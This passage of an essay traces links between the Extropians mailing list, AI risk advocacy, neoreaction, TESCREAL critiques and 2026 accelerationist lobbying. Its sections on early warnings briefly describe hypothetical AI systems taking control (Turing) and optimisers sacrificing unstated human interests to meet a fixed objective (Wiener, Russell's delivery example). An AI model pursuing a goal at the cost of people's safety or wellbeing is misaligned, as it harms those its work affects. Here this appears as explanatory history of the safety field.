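Thiel, whose donations had helped Yudkowsky's institute grow, became one of the harshest critics of people who warn about AI. In private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, he said the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wanted to stop science. He gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples, according to recordings reported by *The Washington Post*. He feared that people frightened enough of a catastrophe would accept a world government to prevent it.

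Without the theology, this is close to More's fear of an authoritarian world government. It is a reasonable worry about Bostrom's proposals for global policing. Yudkowsky's treaty would also need intrusive inspections and a threat of force, but countries have inspected one another's nuclear sites for decades without merging into one state.

Thiel's politics may have changed less than the aims of the institute he funded. Alliance for the Future's manifesto quotes a 2009 passage in which Thiel, then still a donor to the institute, warned that technology would not guarantee freedom and that nobody could ignore politics. At the time, the institute still hoped to build the kind of machine that Yudkowsky now wants governments to ban. There is no sign that Thiel learned his libertarianism from the extropians, although he gave money to several groups associated with them.

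### Did neoreaction come from the same blogs?

Neoreaction is a movement of writers, active since about 2007, who reject democracy and want states to be run like companies, under a powerful chief executive. Its best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, a programmer who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. Some critics trace the movement to Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

Yarvin commented on Overcoming Bias and debated Hanson in 2010 about Hanson's plan to let betting markets guide government policy. Michael Anissimov, the Singularity Institute's former media director, later ran a neoreactionary blog called More Right, a play on the name LessWrong. Chau had Yarvin on his podcast and ranked the episode "among the best", according to Transformer.

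Anissimov clearly moved from one movement to the other. Yarvin is not a clear case, because he had already worked out a political theory when he started his own blog in 2007. His pen name also came from elsewhere. He explained in *Interview with Curtis Yarvin* (Raskin) that he had used "Mencius" on Reddit or Hacker News, and that "Moldbug" was a pun on "goldbug" from his posts about economics. Nick Land, the movement's other main theorist, was already writing at Warwick in the 1990s, before either blog existed.

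Some of neoreaction's most thorough critics also came from the blogs. In 2013 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of LessWrong's most popular writers, published a long rebuttal, *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*. That same year, Yudkowsky denied that More Right was an offshoot of LessWrong. Neoreactionaries found readers, opponents and at least one recruit through the blogs, but Yarvin and Land already had their main ideas.

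Neoreaction also conflicts with More's rejection of authoritarian rule. Extropians and neoreactionaries do both favor many small, competing jurisdictions, an idea libertarians had discussed long before either movement began.

### Who lobbies for speed in 2026

Leading the Future, the largest organisation that lobbies for faster AI development, has no visible connection to the extropians. It is a network of political action committees, which raise money to influence elections. It started in August 2025 with $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Fortune (2025). It supports candidates from both parties who oppose strict AI rules.

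Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces the campaign's staff and tactics to the cryptocurrency industry's lobbying, and especially to Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Digital money therefore did affect AI politics, but through consultants the crypto industry hired long after Finney wrote for *Extropy*.

The network also had a White House ally in David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a billion-dollar campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *No, there’s a $1 billion plot by the ‘Doomer Industrial Complex’*). Donors such as Dustin Moskovitz have spent heavily on AI safety, but people have many other reasons to distrust AI, including fear for their jobs and privacy.

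Not all American conservatives agree with Sacks. In March 2026 the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance and other conservative groups formed a coalition for tougher AI rules and planned to spend at least $10 million that year, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). The policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Failing the Future* that maximal accelerationism is "more luxury belief than policy platform", because voters will stop AI if politicians ignore its risks. He says the movement's political operatives have not yet learned this.

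The administration has since moved somewhat towards oversight. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). One of the six is OpenAI, whose president helped fund Leading the Future.

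Some members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and another would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Alliance has been asking Congress to override stronger state laws, but none of the three proposals would do so. None has passed, so American companies can still develop AI about as fast as they like, but the administration no longer treats all concern about safety as a plot.

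### The extropians who went elsewhere

James Hughes developed his criticism of the extropians into a left-wing alternative he called democratic transhumanism. In his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), he argued that people should have a right to enhance themselves and that governments should help everyone afford it. He ran the World Transhumanist Association for several years and founded IEET with Bostrom in 2004.

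The novelist Charles Stross took many of the ideas in *Accelerando* from years of reading the Extropians list, according to More's comment on Roots of Progress. Stross later criticised technology billionaires who treat science fiction as a plan. Giulio Prisco still likes cryptocurrency as an economy outside the control of governments and large companies, but in Turing Church he objects to organisations that let software make their decisions, because he wants people to make the important ones.

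Max More spent most of his career on cryonics rather than politics. He ran Alcor, the company he had joined as a student, for about a decade, and in August 2014 he told the list that Alcor was freezing Hal Finney.

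## How strong is the case for a shared origin?

There is strong evidence for a shared origin where people worked together, but similar hopes are only weak evidence. Former members of the Extropians list founded the first organisations concerned with AI risk, but scientists had warned about machines with the wrong aims more than 30 years before the list began. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go much further. They argue that people who fear advanced AI and people who want to speed it up belong to the same intellectual tradition, which grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

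### Seven movements in one word

Gebru and Torres call this family TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. By rationalism they mean the community around LessWrong. Cosmism began as a 19th-century Russian movement that hoped to raise the dead and settle space, but they mainly mean the modern version that Ben Goertzel promoted. They introduced the acronym in 2023 and published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024.

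*The TESCREAL Bundle* seeks to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Jaiswal (2025), it draws on the writings of leading figures, press investigations into projects and funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. It concludes that the seven movements it examines share ancestors, members, rich donors, discriminatory attitudes, and a belief that AGI will bring either utopia or apocalypse.

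They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because nobody can list what people should and should not use it for. This is a serious engineering argument, but it would be just as strong if the people building AGI had never heard of transhumanism.

The claim that the movements shared people has the most support. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg all took part in the extropian mailing list, and Peter Thiel gave money to several of the groups that followed. But some of the later movements' ideas came from outside the extropians. Peter Singer's arguments about famine relief reached effective altruism independently of them, and the founders of e/acc credited Nick Land as an influence.

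In Truthdig, Torres compared e/acc with longtermism to argue that they share a utopia. Both sides hope that AGI will help civilization spread through space. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, has written that if future people are well enough off, a civilization twice as large is twice as good. On the e/acc side, Guillaume Verdon wants civilization to grow because growth uses more energy. Torres acknowledged that the two sides disagree about regulation and about the danger, which Verdon puts at "zero or near zero", but still considered it a family dispute. Torres told Religion News Service in 2026 (*Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*) that such disputes can be vicious but are among people "who share most everything else".

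For a while, Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile, according to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. But he took the word from his critics, who coined it, so his profile isn't evidence of where he got his ideas.

### Shared premises and shared beliefs

Ozy Brennan accepted part of the thesis in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan argued that Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely decide the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant who met a Republican and a Democrat would similarly notice how much they agree on, including elections, free speech and equality before the law. Brennan thought the acronym could help outsiders notice such shared assumptions.

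Brennan complained that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven ideas as if they accepted all of them. An effective altruist, for example, can fear AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also objected to treating philosophers' strange thought experiments as plans and to judging movements by their worst members, such as the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fraud effective altruists condemned.

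Brennan argues that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts more than philosophy. Someone who expects AI to threaten humanity within 30 years will worry more about AI than about the climate, whatever their philosophy. This is mostly true if the risk is several per cent, because so many people now alive would die. But philosophy matters if the risk is one in a billion, because only someone who gives enormous weight to future people would then make it the top priority.

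James Hughes, a longtime left-wing critic of the extropians, was harsher. In 2023 he and Eli Sennesh called the TESCREAL thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory that groups together philosophies whose principles are incompatible. Hughes used to run the World Transhumanist Association, so he was defending a movement he had helped to build. Brennan also wrote from a sympathetic position, since *Asterisk* is close to effective altruism.

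Torres has since answered some of these objections. In a list of frequently asked questions, Torres wrote that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals do not count as TESCREALists. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres describes an imaginary man at a Silicon Valley party, Bendisi, who expects AI to design its own successors, end poverty and then colonize the universe at close to the speed of light. Plenty of people in the industry hold some version of these views, but an invented example can't show where they learned them, which a historian would need to know.

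In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) described TESCREAL as a name for both the dominant worldview in Silicon Valley and the history that explains it. This makes the seven movements' disagreements less of a problem, since people can share a general outlook and still disagree. But it also makes the historical claim harder to test, because if the word means whatever Silicon Valley mostly believes, we would expect its companies to fit.

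Torres also wrote there that every major company racing to build superintelligence "directly emerged" from the movement. That is not true of all of them, since Google began as a search engine and the Chinese company DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. DeepMind comes closest, because of Shane Legg's earlier jobs and Thiel's investment. The evidence about Anthropic is also better than it used to be. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) discusses a November 2026 *New York Times* profile that describes Dario Amodei talking excitedly in 2007 about Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, and how Kurzweil and Yudkowsky influenced him. But Kurzweil's book was a bestseller, and people could read it without knowing any extropians.

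Torres discovered transhumanism through the same book, belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019, and worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel. Torres therefore knows these people well, but is also campaigning against them. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (Midlane, 2025), Torres said the purpose of a new podcast was "To destroy the TESCREAL movement!" and then admitted that this was a bit grandiose. In November 2026 Torres was setting up an anti-TESCREAL institute and looking for donors. Gebru's own institute studies the harm that AI does now, and she thinks talk of extinction distracts from it.

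### The charge of eugenics

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves and count transhumanism as part of the second. As Jaiswal explains, the first wave began with Francis Galton in the 19th century. Its proponents tried to change the population over generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation.

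The *First Monday* paper links transhumanism to eugenics mainly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom's history of the movement credits Huxley with the word. But Globaia's guide to the paper dates the movement to the late 1980s, about 30 years after the word, and none of the ten books on the extropians' main reading list is by Huxley. The shared word is weak evidence that More and Bell got their ideas from him.

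Extropian politics were also very different from those of the eugenics movement. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, while More wanted governments to have no say in what people did to their own bodies. He therefore opposed that kind of coercion, but people who are free to choose can still share a prejudice about which traits are improvements. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks discussed the possibility that less gifted people would have more children, although he didn't expect it to matter.

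The most damaging evidence is an email Bostrom sent to the list in 1996. In a discussion about stating offensive opinions bluntly, he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people and that he believed this was true. He also used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the remark. In January 2023, after learning that someone was searching the archive for embarrassing messages, he published the email with an apology. He called it disgusting, said it did not represent his views "then or now", and wrote that he had first apologized within a day of sending it.

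Critics thought the apology was inadequate because Bostrom did not reject the idea that genes explain differences in intelligence between groups. He said the question was outside his expertise and left it to others. Oxford investigated, and Bostrom later reported that the university did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

The email is good evidence that someone who later led the field expressed a racist belief on the list. It also fits Gebru and Torres's complaint about the movement's preoccupation with IQ. But it can't establish how common such beliefs were. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, calls racism, ableism and similar attitudes "widespread" in the movement to build AGI. Testing that claim would require a survey comparing people in AI with people in similar jobs. Gebru and Torres's paper in *First Monday* instead quotes prominent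 figures. Other writers have nevertheless adopted the charge. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, refers to the field's "deep ties to eugenics" and relies on Gebru and Torres for much of that history.

Bostrom's email also has no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, since the argument that it would be requires no claim about race. Anyone's views can be traced to earlier ones, including the critics'. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their language about false utopias to religious and political arguments of the early and mid-20th century. Even if that history is right, it gives no reason to think the critics are wrong.

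### Two friendlier histories

Jon Evans, a novelist and former technology columnist, tells a more sympathetic story in *Extropia's Children*, which follows the extropians' ideas into rationalism, effective altruism, AI safety and cryptocurrency. He has no obvious grudge, but a story like his needs a main character, and a teenager who joins a mailing list and ends up warning the world about AI makes a very good one. That may be why he overstates the list's role in effective altruism.

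David McFadzean, a former administrator of the list, credits the extropians with much of modern technology. He can report who knew whom, which outsiders often get wrong, but he has a stake in the claim because his own past becomes more important if the list changed the world. The same is true of Max More, who wrote about e/acc's unacknowledged extropian roots.

Torres dislikes the extropians' influence and McFadzean is proud of it, but both consider it enormous. Their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between a critic and an admirer would usually be, because both started with people who later became famous and then looked into those people's pasts.

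This method is bound to make the list look important. The list's archive contains about 130,000 messages on a wide range of subjects. If one message in 10,000 happened to resemble an idea that later became influential, a historian could find 13 apparent predictions, even if nobody outside the list ever read them. Researchers also talked about the future of AI in university corridors and company canteens, but those conversations left no searchable record.

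Famous former members cause a similar problem. About 2,000 people wrote to the archived list. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 people built the AI risk movement and 20 of them had been on the list. The list would look like the movement's origin, even though 99 per cent of the people who wrote to it hadn't helped build the movement. The 20 might also have joined because they were already fascinated by superintelligence, in which case they might have met somewhere else.

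Meetings that had practical results are better evidence of a shared origin than early messages that resemble later ideas. For example, Yudkowsky met his institute's first donor on the extropians' mailing list. Bostrom's 1998 message objecting to trusting a superintelligence's ethics is easy to find, but there is little sign that it changed Yudkowsky's mind.

### Warnings from before the list

*TASRA* (2023), a survey of AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, begins its history of the subject with fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920. Computer scientists followed, including Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass people and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

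Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, explained in 1960 how machines could do harm while following instructions. He argued that if a machine acts too quickly for people to step in before it finishes, its makers must be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they really want.

I. J. Good had already combined several of these ideas in a 1959 lecture, 32 years before Metzger set up the list. Once a machine can design a better machine, he argued, an "explosion" will follow. It might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so he thought it important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". He did not explain how to give a machine such an aim, which is the problem Yudkowsky later called Friendly AI.

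Good's thinking also reached the extropians by a known route, because Vernor Vinge quoted him in the 1993 paper that they spent years discussing.

### How Russell and Hinton came to worry

Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. They ended the first edition, in 1995, by asking what would happen if the field succeeded. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell traced the danger to the field's usual method of giving a machine a fixed objective and making the machine as good as possible at achieving it.

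He had given a mathematical version of the argument in 2014, in a reply to Jaron Lanier on Edge.org. Suppose a machine controls *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them. It will often push the other *n* − *k* to extreme values if that helps even slightly. For example, a program that plans deliveries and is judged only on speed will use any amount of fuel and keep the drivers awake all night to save a minute. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine will sacrifice it more thoroughly. This argument owes more to Wiener and engineering than to anything in *Extropy*.

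Still, Russell had some ties to the extropian circle, as did some of his allies. The third edition of his textbook discussed Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI several years before Russell began to campaign on AI risk. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) records that the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute, founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012. In April 2014, Russell and three physicists, including Stephen Hawking, wrote a widely read article on the danger of AI. Tallinn also helped to found the Future of Life Institute a month later.

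Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto team behind the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, came to the subject much later. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer thought so.

His reasons came from his own research. He had spent decades trying to make computers learn as brains do, and had assumed that brains were better at it. But GPT-4 knew far more than any one person, even though large language models had at most about one trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion. He concluded that the models might have a better way of learning. Thousands of identical copies of a model can also study different things and then combine the changes to their connections, so that every copy knows what any of them has learned. People have to teach each other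 through language, which is slow.

Hinton had heard the warnings long before they alarmed him. He discussed superintelligence with Bostrom at a meeting in 2015, according to a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom. He already doubted that less intelligent beings could control more intelligent ones, but he did not expect superintelligence for decades. He carried on with his research, telling Bostrom that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". Bostrom may have familiarized him with the argument, but Hinton attributes his later alarm to progress in AI.

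Both men were describing their own motives, and people are not always reliable about these, as Yudkowsky's confusion over his own dates shows. But Hinton's explanation at least fits the timing, since he spoke out within weeks of GPT-4's release and eight years after he talked to Bostrom.

### Three claims about the list

People who trace AI risk advocacy to the extropians may be making any of three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

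| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People first stated the worry on the list | A message older than any similar warning | An earlier text with the same argument |
| The worry became a movement there | Founders, donors and staff who met through the list | Similar organisations that began elsewhere at the same time |
| Without the list there would be no such movement | Well-informed people who organised only after meeting its members | People who organised without any such contact |

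Good's lecture disproves the claim that worry about AI risk began on the extropians' mailing list. Members may have been the first to propose narrower ideas, but this is hard to check because the messages from before July 1996 are lost.

The claim that the worry became a movement among the list's members has much better support. Unlike Turing, Wiener and Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom founded organisations to deal with the danger, and they did so with people and money from the extropian circle. Tallinn connects that circle to the later institutes at Cambridge and elsewhere. But the claim needs qualifying, because most recruits arrived through later forums such as LessWrong, and Yudkowsky's institute spent its first years trying to build a superintelligence.

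Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, goes further and argues that the movement's origins still determine what AI safety means. Bostrom's definition of existential risk counts a permanent failure to become posthuman as a disaster. Torres concludes from this that, to the field's founders, a "safe" AI is one that brings about a posthuman utopia, in which the human species would probably disappear. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's definition, but it doesn't apply to anyone who joined the field later only to prevent extinction.

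The claim that there would be no movement without the list is the hardest to judge, because it can't be tested. Hinton's case counts against it. GPT-4 would have alarmed some researchers even if Yudkowsky had never written anything, and Hinton was famous enough for newspapers to report his concerns. Suppose that from 2012 onwards, as neural networks improved, there was a 10 per cent chance each year that some other group of scientists would organise around the danger. The chance of this happening at least once by the end of 2023 would be 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72 per cent. The real figure could be much higher or lower, but on this view the list mainly affected when the movement started.

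The extropian origin probably affected the AI risk movement's ideas too. If physicists and computer scientists had started the movement in the 2010s instead, it might have focused more on weapons, jobs and faulty software, and less on settling the galaxy. It would also have started without the theories, donors and trained staff that the older groups had built up over more than ten years.

### Accelerationism by the same tests

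Calls for faster technological progress are older than the Extropians list. Marinetti was praising the beauty of speed in 1909. Land's group at Warwick was also writing about runaway capitalism while the list was still young.

The extropians turned enthusiasm for technology into a movement with a magazine, a doctrine and conferences. But e/acc began 16 years after the Extropy Institute closed, and e/acc's founders named other sources. To support the claim that e/acc descended directly from the extropians, a historian would need something like an early draft or interview in which Verdon or bayeslord credited Max More, the magazine or the extropians' mailing list.

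Even without the extropians, there would almost certainly be pressure to develop AI quickly, because companies and investors expect to make money from it. The founders of e/acc, however, were reacting against Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who had found some of their first readers, critics and supporters on the extropians' mailing list. Without the extropians, e/acc might have had no opposing position to react against.
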